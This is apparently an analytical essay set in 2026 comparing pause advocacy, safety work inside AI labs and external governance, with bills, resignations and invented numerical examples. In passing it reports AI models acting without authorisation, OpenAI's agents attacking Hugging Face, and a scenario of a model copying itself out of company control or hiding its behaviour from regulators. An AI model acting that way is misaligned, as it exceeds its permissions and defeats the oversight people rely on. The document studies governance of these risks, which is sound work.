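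Under a strict limit, no amount of expected benefit justifies going past it, but an estimate of the risk still helps decide whether the limit applies. Few people would forbid driving, though every trip endangers others, so the limit has to start at some probability of harm. A 10% chance of killing everyone is far beyond anything people accept in other industries, and a 0.1% chance still means 8 million expected deaths. Someone who put the risk at one in a billion could reasonably think the limit didn't apply.

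The limit also has to specify what counts as taking part. Alexander criticises a view that would require alignment researchers to quit along with everyone else. Carlsmith thinks it is right for some of the safety researchers he knows to work even at companies he considers more harmful than Anthropic. A person could hold that training a more capable model is forbidden but testing it for deception is allowed, although that line is harder to draw when the tests help the company release the model.

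A person who considers some jobs at AI labs morally unacceptable should rule those out first and then compare the remaining strategies. If that excludes every job at a frontier company, the person has to choose between pause advocacy and external governance, even if working inside a lab would have lowered the risk more. A foundation whose board includes both people with such moral limits and people who judge lab work by its estimated benefits can't average the two views. It can still fund work inside labs with money from those who accept it and outside work with money from those who don't.

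## What external governance does and where it can fail

A law can require every AI company to take a costly precaution, so that none loses ground to careless competitors by taking it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Schiff (2026) applies this reasoning to independent monitors inside AI companies. He calls them one of the most promising suggestions so far and says only legislation can make every company accept them.

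External governance lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the rules address the real danger, officials can tell when a company breaks them, and the company loses more by breaking them than by obeying. American bills use "catastrophic" for events far short of extinction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, applies the term to a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still want protection against disasters of that size.

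### How each constraint works

Disclosure laws require companies to publish how they assess and limit risks, and to report incidents to officials. California passed one, SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to report when they lose control of a model or when someone steals its weights, the numbers that training produces. If the risk is small, disclosure is little burden and builds a record of how rarely things go wrong. It can also give warning of a large risk, but someone with the power to act has to respond.

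Independent testing checks a company's claims against what its models do. Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make such audits mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that a test's value depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, fewer than 2% of the flagged models are dangerous. If one in five is dangerous, 80% of the flagged models are dangerous, but so are 5% of the models that pass.

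Under a licensing regime, a company needs approval before it can release a model. With the same invented test, the regime delays about 62 safe models for every dangerous one it stops in the low-risk world. In the high-risk world, it stops four dangerous models for every safe one it delays, but still lets a fifth of the dangerous ones through. A licence that covers only release also misses the models a company keeps for its own use, which are often its most capable.

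External evaluators can also work inside a company and examine its models. They may notice a problem during training, months before release tests would reveal it, if the risk is large, while a small risk would mean the company had paid some extra salaries and taken on some worry about trade secrets. However, these evaluators face the same loyalties and social pressure as employees, so it matters who pays them and whom they report to.

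Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A developer liable for the damage expects to lose $100 million, so it has good reason to spend $30 million on a precaution that halves the chance. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of a $100 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion. Liability therefore works best against ordinary accidents. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so liability reduces that risk only where the precautions against ordinary accidents also help prevent extinction.

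The strongest constraint is a legal power to halt a model's training or use. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding of danger. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

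Officials will seldom use this power if the risk is small, and its main drawback will then be the occasional mistaken order. If the risk is large, the power could stop a training run that nothing else would. But the developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and that will be difficult if the model hides what it is doing. A provisional order and the final order that follows it last four and a half months in total, which is short if alignment researchers need years.

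### The proposals of late 2026

In his November sequel to the essay on pacing, Amodei goes beyond outside evaluators and outlines a fuller law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. He still opposes a general pause.

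The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill relies on private "independent verification organizations", which the Commerce Department would license and the largest developers would have to hire. The policy site Policy Gradients praises this design, arguing that specialists in the AI industry have more capacity than a government office and an incentive to compete. Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

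Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills and a third. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

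| Proposal | Who checks the models | Distinctive power or limit | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essays | Outside evaluators placed in each company | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | A company head's proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | No binding federal safety standards | A House bill without a Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate |
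| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed in each company | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models improve and demand "meaningful human oversight" of development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

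None of these bills is law. Any that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The White House has moved faster through its SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as a formal version of the administration's current practice. A president can drop that practice more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

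### What voluntary policies leave out

Frontier AI companies already write their own safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards, and promise to withhold a model if those safeguards are missing. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) compares these policies with the arrangements for nuclear accidents, pandemics and critical infrastructure failures. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how companies behave.

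It finds that the policies focus on preventing a disaster and neglect what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. Each trigger applies inside one company and to one kind of hazard. The policies have no explicit trigger or response for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to make itself smarter, so the people involved might discuss this case for the first time during the crisis.

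Mengesha expects companies to underinvest in such preparation, because everyone benefits from it while a few firms bear the cost. A vague promise also leaves managers free to change course under competitive pressure. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players had to contribute jointly to avoid a disaster. When they did not know where the danger began, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI companies are in a similar position because they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous.

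Voluntary commitments are therefore likely to fail when keeping them would put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. If every company reserved this right, one careless developer could release all the others from their promises. A company can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did, by Zarkesh's account, when it dropped its commitment to pause.

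Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act and what they would then do. Companies might post a bond that they would lose if they didn't act as promised. People who disagree about the probability of a scenario can still file plans for it, which makes the registry useful under deep uncertainty. It could also create false confidence, because an organisation can file a detailed plan that it has no intention or ability to carry out.

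Another remedy is to make companies' own policies legally binding. The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a violation that lasted all year would cost at most 0.7% of revenue. Companies would still choose their own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the regulator, so a law of this kind also gives them a reason to commit to less.

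### Whether governance is the robust choice

External governance looks robust because people with very different risk estimates can want the same rules. Sceptics get protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and people who expect extinction get a regulator with the power to stop a training run. The earlier invented comparison assumed that external governance would give up 1% of the future's value and remove 20% of the risk. Under those assumptions, it was the only strategy with an acceptable result at both low and high risk.

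At a 50% risk, a result is acceptable only if the gain is at least 6%, so the rules must remove at least 14% of the risk. The next table adds one failure at a time.

| What goes wrong | Share of risk removed | Net gain at 1% risk | Net gain at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | −0.8 | +9 |
| A quarter of the danger comes from developers the law cannot reach | 15% | −0.85 | +6.5 |
| Thresholds also miss a tenth of the remaining danger | 13.5% | −0.87 | +5.75 |
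| The rules also come too late for half of what remains | 6.75% | −0.93 | +2.4 |

Governance can survive the first of these failures, but not the first two together. The sceptic hardly notices the difference, since the loss at a 1% risk stays below 1% throughout. Nearly all the damage falls in the high-risk case, so governance that fails is still cheap, but it no longer does enough for the people who are most worried. (If late rules also cost half as much, the last figure rises only to 2.9.)

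Delay is a serious possibility. Of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to say hello. *Congress moves at tech pace* offers a counterexample: the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

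A new regulator also needs staff. The July FRONTIER Act gives nearly all the work of writing rules and licensing verifiers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post. The official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules.

The July bill's thresholds also have gaps. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the regulator may raise that number but not lower it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match such a model after two years with a ninth of the computing power and stay outside the law. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a verifier. An independent laboratory that spent $20 billion on superintelligence and sold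 nothing would not have to hire one, though an emergency order could still apply to its models.

Rules that slow American companies may also erode their short lead over Chinese ones. If American companies waited 90 days before each new generation and Chinese companies did not, four generations would use up even a twelve-month lead. Disclosure and testing take much less time, so they are less likely to erode that lead than limits on the pace of development. A country that expects an agreement with China can accept longer waits.

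Rules can also address the wrong danger. The July bill counts harm from a single incident, so it fits a cyberattack better than a gradual loss of human control with no single disastrous incident. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including any lawful use of AI to entrench its own power. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth come closer to addressing the danger that worries people like Coxon, but they would do little to stop a terrorist from misusing a model already on sale.

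The July bill's safety standard would require verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability of each into account. Informed people reach opposite answers to this expected-value calculation. A verifier who puts the risk at 0.1% could approve a model that another, who puts it at 25%, would reject, and each developer chooses its own verifier. The regulator could limit this problem by approving verifiers' methods in advance and revoking the licences of verifiers whose approved models turn out to be unsafe, but revocation would come too late if a model caused human extinction.

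### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. The suspicion is that leading companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 6% at one just above the July bill's top threshold, which works out at about $1.7 billion a year. The charge therefore has some force for medium-sized firms but little for start-ups, which the top tier exempts.

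Industry influence can also weaken rules. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and the bipartisan House draft appeared (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic circulated a confidential bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

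In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had advocated them openly since June.

Sacks and Hashim both suspect self-interest, but their complaints lead to opposite remedies. If the rules shut out competitors, Congress should loosen them or exempt more firms, but if they protect the leading companies from stricter regulation, Congress should tighten them. Either way, we can't tell what a proposal would do from the company's motive, and a rule that profits Anthropic might still prevent a disaster.

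The better answer to the charge is to take decisions away from the companies. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included consumer groups and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits. The SAFE AI Act follows this approach most closely, since its evaluators would work for the government. That makes it harder for a company to shop for a lenient evaluator, but the government would have to recruit specialists whom the companies can pay far more. The December bills also go well beyond Anthropic's draft, which is some evidence that the industry does not control what Congress proposes.

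### Keeping a later pause possible

Some measures are useful to people who would not pause AI development today but want the option later. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If the risk is small, the switch stays unused and is a small burden. The switch would not stop a model that has already copied itself elsewhere.

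Evaluators inside companies could tell competitors whether a company had really stopped training. Anthropic's six-week delay was weaker because competitors had no such confirmation. The evaluators could not verify an international pause by themselves. The SAFE AI Act's limits would do the most to enable a pause, because they can apply to the inputs to development as well as to capabilities. A regulator could therefore tighten them step by step until training stopped, without a new law from Congress.

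Other provisions could lock in a weak regime. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including audits and incident reports. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. The July bill also made its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so no other agency could act on those grounds if that procedure proved too slow.

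By December the politics had shifted, and none of the three main bills overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A weak federal law does much less damage if states can add to it, and the regulator it creates could later enforce a stronger law.

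Whether to accept a weak law depends on how it affects the chance of getting a strong one. Suppose a weak law removes 5% of the risk and a strong law 20%, and that without the weak law there is a 50% chance of getting the strong one. Holding out for the strong law then removes 10% of the risk in expectation. Accepting the weak law is better if the strong one still has more than a one-in-three chance of replacing it. The chance could fall below that if the weak law stops states and other agencies from acting, or if lawmakers decide they have already dealt with AI.

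## How the strategies help or hinder one another

Accepting a weak law can prevent a strong one from passing, and the three strategies can also interfere with one another. A campaign against AI companies may drive out the employees who make those companies safer, or it may help those employees get a bigger budget. Combining the strategies can therefore achieve more or less than the total of what each would achieve alone.

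### Why the gains do not add up

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if the race continues and 10% after a global pause, and the chance of such a pause is 10%. The overall risk is then 37%. Pause advocacy could double the chance of a pause, and work inside AI labs could make the race less dangerous. The table combines these effects in several ways, again with invented numbers.

| What people do | Chance of a pause | Risk if the race continues | Overall risk |
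|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 10% | 40% | 37% |
| Pause advocacy alone | 20% | 40% | 34% |
| Inside steering alone | 10% | 30% | 28% |
| Both, with no effect on each other | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| Both, and the campaign drives out safety staff | 20% | 33% | 28.4% |
| Both, and the campaign wins safety staff more resources | 20% | 27% | 23.6% |

Alone, the pause campaign removes 3 percentage points of risk and inside steering removes 9. Together they remove 11, because inside steering makes the race safer and so leaves less danger for a pause to prevent. If the campaign also drives safety staff out of the companies, the two strategies together do slightly worse than inside steering alone. The campaign does more harm than good once it undoes more than a quarter of what the insiders achieve.

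The strategies may also help each other. Carlsmith names three "security factors" for developing advanced AI: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Restraint gives researchers time, which helps little if they make no progress, and evaluation shows when restraint is necessary. Employees of AI companies do much of the safety research, outside evaluators can measure the risk, and campaigners and legislators can bring about restraint. If a funder paid only for pause campaigns, the campaigners might win a pause that nobody was ready to use.

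A company can also influence the law. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) criticises the company at length but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Campaigners affect legislation too, though the direction is harder to predict. A demand for a complete halt can make a licensing law look moderate, or it can help opponents present every AI law as a step towards a ban.

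### The argument of "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, posted on 31 October 2026, is about a conflict of this kind. He objects that SURA, the call to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. Under SURA, employees who take alignment seriously should quit even if they do alignment research, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors. Going by Mowshowitz's summary, the argument runs as follows:

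1. A global pause is the best plan and people should try for it, but it probably won't happen.
2. A large share of the futures that go well therefore depend on a fallback, in which safety-minded companies spend their lead on alignment.
3. A global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking compliance, whereas the fallback needs companies whose staff take alignment seriously.
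4. Telling those staff to quit, or those companies to stop, ruins the fallback.
5. It does not even help to bring about a global pause, and may make one less likely.
6. People should therefore campaign for a global pause and prepare the fallback, without calling for unilateral stops.

Calls to stop would have little to recommend them if they made a global pause less likely. The choice is harder if they make a pause more likely but the fallback less likely to succeed, and it then depends on how difficult alignment is. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under a verified slowdown, and a 40% chance if the leading company spends part of its lead on safety.

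If the chance of a global pause is 10%, and calls to quit reduce the fallback's chance of success by a tenth, from 40% to 36%, the calls have to double the chance of a pause, to 20%, to make up for the damage. But someone who gives the fallback only a 5% chance of success has much less to lose. If that falls by a tenth, to 4.5%, the chance of a pause only has to rise from 10% to 10.7%.

Alexander accepts that SURA makes sense for people who think that alignment is nearly hopeless under the fallback, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help raise awareness. He accepts the same for people who think racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, which is close to the moral objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* and to Pace's.

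The value of the fallback also depends on how long the lead is. CA23 argues that Anthropic may end up with a lead of less than a month. At the research speeds assumed earlier, a one-month lead would allow the equivalent of about eight and a half months of human research, compared with 51 months for a six-month lead. If CA23 is right, calls to quit risk less than Alexander fears.

Irving objects that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving's conditional pause would leave much of the fallback intact, but it doesn't address Alexander's complaint about alignment researchers who quit, because researchers who have left the company can't work on its models during the pause.

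### Whether a few departures do harm

Mowshowitz agrees that a good outcome may well depend on the fallback and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he disagrees about what it implies for particular actions. He thinks many of the disputed actions help both plans, though not equally. For instance, a public warning might persuade a senator to support a treaty and a board to give its alignment team more computing power.

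He grants that SURA would damage the fallback if everyone followed it, but thinks it is unclear whether it would be good or bad for a few more people to leave. He expects that reasonable calls to stop would help even the fallback, while extreme ones could harm it.

Alexander and Mowshowitz can both be right, because the first resignation and the hundredth have different effects. In a hypothetical group of 100 safety-minded employees, the first to resign publicly adds 10 units of benefit by raising awareness. Each later resignation adds 80% as much as the one before, since reporters and politicians have already heard the story. Each departure also weakens the fallback by 2 units.

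The eighth resignation is then still just worthwhile, because it adds 2.1 units and loses 2, but the ninth is not. Eight departures produce a net gain of about 26 units, while all 100 people leaving would produce a net loss of about 150. It would therefore be a serious mistake to advise all the safety-minded people in this group to quit, but also wrong to advise them all to stay.

The real numbers are unknown. Each departure could do more harm as a team shrinks, if the remaining researchers can no longer finish a project or win an argument with management. The benefit could also grow for a while, because several resignations in one week are harder to dismiss than one. Mowshowitz's uncertainty about whether departures help or hurt overall is reasonable, but it doesn't support a general call to quit or to stay.

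### The letter and the resignation

Events from July to September 2026 allow a partial test, because some employees who spoke out stayed and another left. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not have to resign to sign it.

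*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) later put the number of signatories at more than 1,300, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Nolan attributes these steps partly to the growing concern. But on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

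Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in the week of 7 September. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, and that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two people still at Anthropic then backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

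Attention spread quickly. On 11 September, Talker News' *Is the race to build AI moving too fast?* (2026) described a petition that was gaining notice after the resignation. A day later, Butterick's *Big AI to humanity* (2026) noted that opinion pieces in major American newspapers were calling for action of any kind. Amodei published the essay on pacing the same day. Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) says that Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously than Altman and Musk did, and that the White House pushed back.

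Coxon's resignation is weak evidence for Alexander's claim that departures ruin the fallback, because he researched how to train models and was not on an alignment team. His leaving may have slowed Anthropic slightly, but that would affect the fallback only if it shortened the company's lead.

The episode is better evidence that people who leave and people who stay can strengthen each other's message. Nolan points out that earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed. The estimate of more than 10% came from Hubinger, who stayed. If he and Marks had left years earlier, they could not have confirmed what people inside Anthropic believed in 2026. But they were responding to Coxon and might not have spoken that week without him.

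### Why the sequence doesn't prove cause

*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) suggests that earlier warnings had little effect because the public was not yet receptive. By September 2026, people outside the industry had already begun to think that AI might concern them, after an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and a series of striking results such as the one on the Navier–Stokes equations.

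The resignation also had help getting attention. Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, which is normal practice. It looked like a well-run campaign, but Lambert thinks nobody involved expected the news to spread so widely.

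All of these are possible causes of the attention, and the executives had their own reasons to speak. The employees' letter had already put pressure on them, both companies had incidents to explain, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic may also have been planning an essay before Coxon resigned.

If the chance that the company heads would call for a slowdown that month was 40% without Coxon's resignation and 70% with it, and the resignation would never have stopped them from calling for one, then there is a 43% chance (30/70) that a call made after the resignation would not have happened without it. If the chance without the resignation was 10% instead of 40%, that figure rises to 86%. Outsiders cannot observe what would have happened without the resignation, so the order of events is compatible with either figure.

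Earlier resignations give some indication of how much the effect of Coxon's resignation depended on the circumstances. If similar warnings had little effect in calmer years, another resignation today may not have as much. An employee who decides to leave because of what happened in September would be judging by the most successful case.

It is also unclear how much the attention achieved. The executives called for pacing but did not agree to halt. Butterick thinks stories of rogue AIs designing supervirus outbreaks arouse fear without showing a path to realistic policy. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that the risk of AI-caused cyberattacks and biological disasters deserves debate. People with such views may be unconvinced by a campaign about extinction but still support laws to prevent smaller disasters.

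In November, Zarkesh credited Anthropic with moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If public concern contributed to the move, that concern helped the fallback as well as the campaign for a pause, as Mowshowitz would expect. If Anthropic moved them for other reasons, the move isn't evidence of whether the strategies conflict.

### Dividing effort between alignment and slowing AI

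Funding one strategy leaves less money for another, even if the two never interfere with each other. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this on the forum LessWrong in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both agreed to stop. They had debated this way before, but this time each persuaded the other on many points and their positions "converged a lot". They published only the final versions, so it is hard to tell how far apart they started.

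Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a satirical summary by an AI, outlines both authors' positions. cousin_it argues that activism to slow AI is undervalued, because AI companies move faster than the rest of society. cousin_it's example is the American campaigner Ralph Nader, whose activism helped make cars safer though he never worked on car technology. cousin_it concludes that funders should move some money towards activism.

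Herd thinks broad arguments of this kind can't settle the matter because the answer depends on the project. The post comes with simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. Herd's first priority is finding out whether alignment results on today's models predict anything about superhuman ones, which people currently judge mostly by intuition. An answer would help a funder choose between the two strategies because it bears directly on how likely alignment is to succeed.

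They agreed that people should work on both, and on better models for deciding between them. A funder who accepts this can no longer treat either strategy as a waste of money, and has a reason to pay for the research Herd wants. The agreement doesn't settle how large each share should be.

The exchange also raises the possibility that some alignment work does harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. If a company trains away the visible signs of a problem, the public sees fewer warning shots (alarming failures that stop short of catastrophe), so people are less afraid and less careful.

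Alignment work inside a lab can raise the overall risk if it makes a halt less likely. Suppose the risk is 20% if the race continues and 5% after a halt, and visible failures give a 50% chance of a halt. The overall risk is then 12.5%. If alignment work removes most of the visible failures and reduces the chance of a halt to 10%, it lowers the overall risk only if it also brings the risk of the race below about 13.3%. Cutting the risk of the race from 20% to 14% would look like a success inside the company but would raise the overall risk to 13.1%.

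Withholding alignment work so that failures can frighten people is dangerous. In Barlark's account, the exchange compares it to playing chicken with the headlights out. A company can avoid the dilemma by both fixing a problem and publishing it. External governance can make this routine, since a law requiring incident reports keeps the evidence public while researchers repair the model. In the example, if full reporting kept the chance of a halt at 50%, the same alignment work would reduce the overall risk to 9.5%.

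One of the statements suggests that, ideally, fewer than 5% of the alignment staff at AI companies would resign loudly, along with a larger share of the capabilities staff. If all the worried employees left, only the optimists would remain. The 5% figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it fits the reasoning about diminishing returns, and it separates alignment staff from capabilities staff, whom SURA treats alike.

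### The best mix and the next step

Alexander's plan is to support a global pause while preparing the fallback. Mowshowitz argues that the world as a whole should do both, but that it doesn't follow that each person or group should, so advice for a whole community can be wrong for the next person who joins it.

Dividing people between strategies can achieve more than putting everyone into one, because each strategy has diminishing returns. The first few people on a project usually take the most valuable tasks, leaving less valuable ones for later arrivals. For example, if *n* people working inside AI companies produce a value of 3√*n* and *n* people working on pause advocacy produce 2√*n*, each strategy needs four times as many people to achieve twice as much. A community of 130 people would then produce the most total value with 90 inside AI companies and 40 in advocacy.

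Now suppose that 120 people work on inside steering and 10 on advocacy. One more person adds about 0.14 inside a company and 0.32 in advocacy, so a newcomer does 2.3 times as much good in advocacy, even though the best division would put more than twice as many people in inside steering. A newcomer who considered only which strategy was better overall would choose inside steering and do less good.

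Personal fit can reverse the answer again. Someone three times as productive at alignment research as at campaigning should still join a company, because that 3 to 1 advantage is larger than the 2.3 to 1 advantage of advocacy. Fit also includes credibility and freedom to speak. People took Hubinger's warning seriously because of his job, but a former employee may be freer to explain a danger to legislators. According to Lambert, many people outside the leading labs find the labs' staff out of touch, so an insider's reputation among colleagues may not carry over to a public campaign.

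The same calculation can also lead too many people to move. The community reaches its best division if 30 of the 120 insiders move to advocacy. But if 90 read the same advice and move, only 30 remain inside and the total value falls from 39.2 to 36.4, below what it was before anyone moved. Anyone giving public advice should therefore say how many people are needed, and those who follow it should check whether enough others have already moved.

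Such advice also requires knowing how money and effort are now divided between the strategies. Herd and cousin_it see substantial amounts in both but, like *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, give no figures. A funder could commission a count fairly cheaply, by asking grantmakers what they funded and organisations how many people they employ, without first settling any argument about the probability of catastrophe.

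### The unilateralist's curse

If five employees have seen the same alarming test result, any one of them can give it to a journalist, and the other four cannot take it back. When several well-meaning people can each take such an action alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

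Suppose publishing the result would do harm, perhaps because it would show rivals how to build a more powerful model. Each employee judges this correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. One employee acting alone would have a 20% chance of publishing. With five employees each acting alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. If they voted and followed the majority, the chance of publication would be about 6%.

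Voting sometimes blocks a publication that would do good. A majority of the five would approve such a publication 94% of the time, whereas at least one of them would publish it almost every time if each could act alone. If a good disclosure helps as much as a bad one hurts, letting each act alone gives better results than voting only when more than about 91% of the disclosures under consideration are good.

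Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts, allow for the likelihood that whoever is most eager to act has made the largest error, or defer to the group's judgment. Asking friends to spread a warning does not serve the same purpose, because people who already agree are poorly placed to catch a mistake.

The curse is weaker where employees fear losing pay or friends if they speak out. If that fear keeps three quarters of the employees who think they should publish from doing so, the chance that at least one of the five publishes something harmful falls from 67% to 23%. The chance that at least one publishes something useful also falls, from nearly 100% to 67%. A workplace can therefore have too little disclosure, and a protected channel to a regulator would help by letting employees raise an alarm without deciding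 alone whether to make the information public.

Changing jobs quietly does not raise this problem, since one person's move has small effects and the next person can still choose differently. A public resignation comes closer, because a single one can occasionally start a national argument. One person's error was less of a danger with the employees' letter, because more than a thousand people had to reach the same conclusion. But only those who agreed signed it, so it did not measure the views of everyone who works on AI.

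The curse also threatens agreements to pause, because any member can end them. If three companies pause together and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that another is cheating, the chance that at least one resumes training by mistake is 49%. Outside evaluators who reduced each company's chance of error to 5% would lower this to 14%. A joint pause won by campaigning therefore depends on external governance to last, and on people inside the companies who are willing to let the evaluators see what is happening.

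## Rules for choosing without an agreed probability

A foundation's board members may agree on what pause advocacy, work inside AI labs and external governance can achieve but still disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Decision theorists have devised several rules for choosing without settling on one probability. Some rules compare only the worst cases, while others measure how far each strategy falls short of the best one or count how often it does well enough. The same table of results can favour any of the three strategies, depending on the rule.

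### One table with three levels of risk

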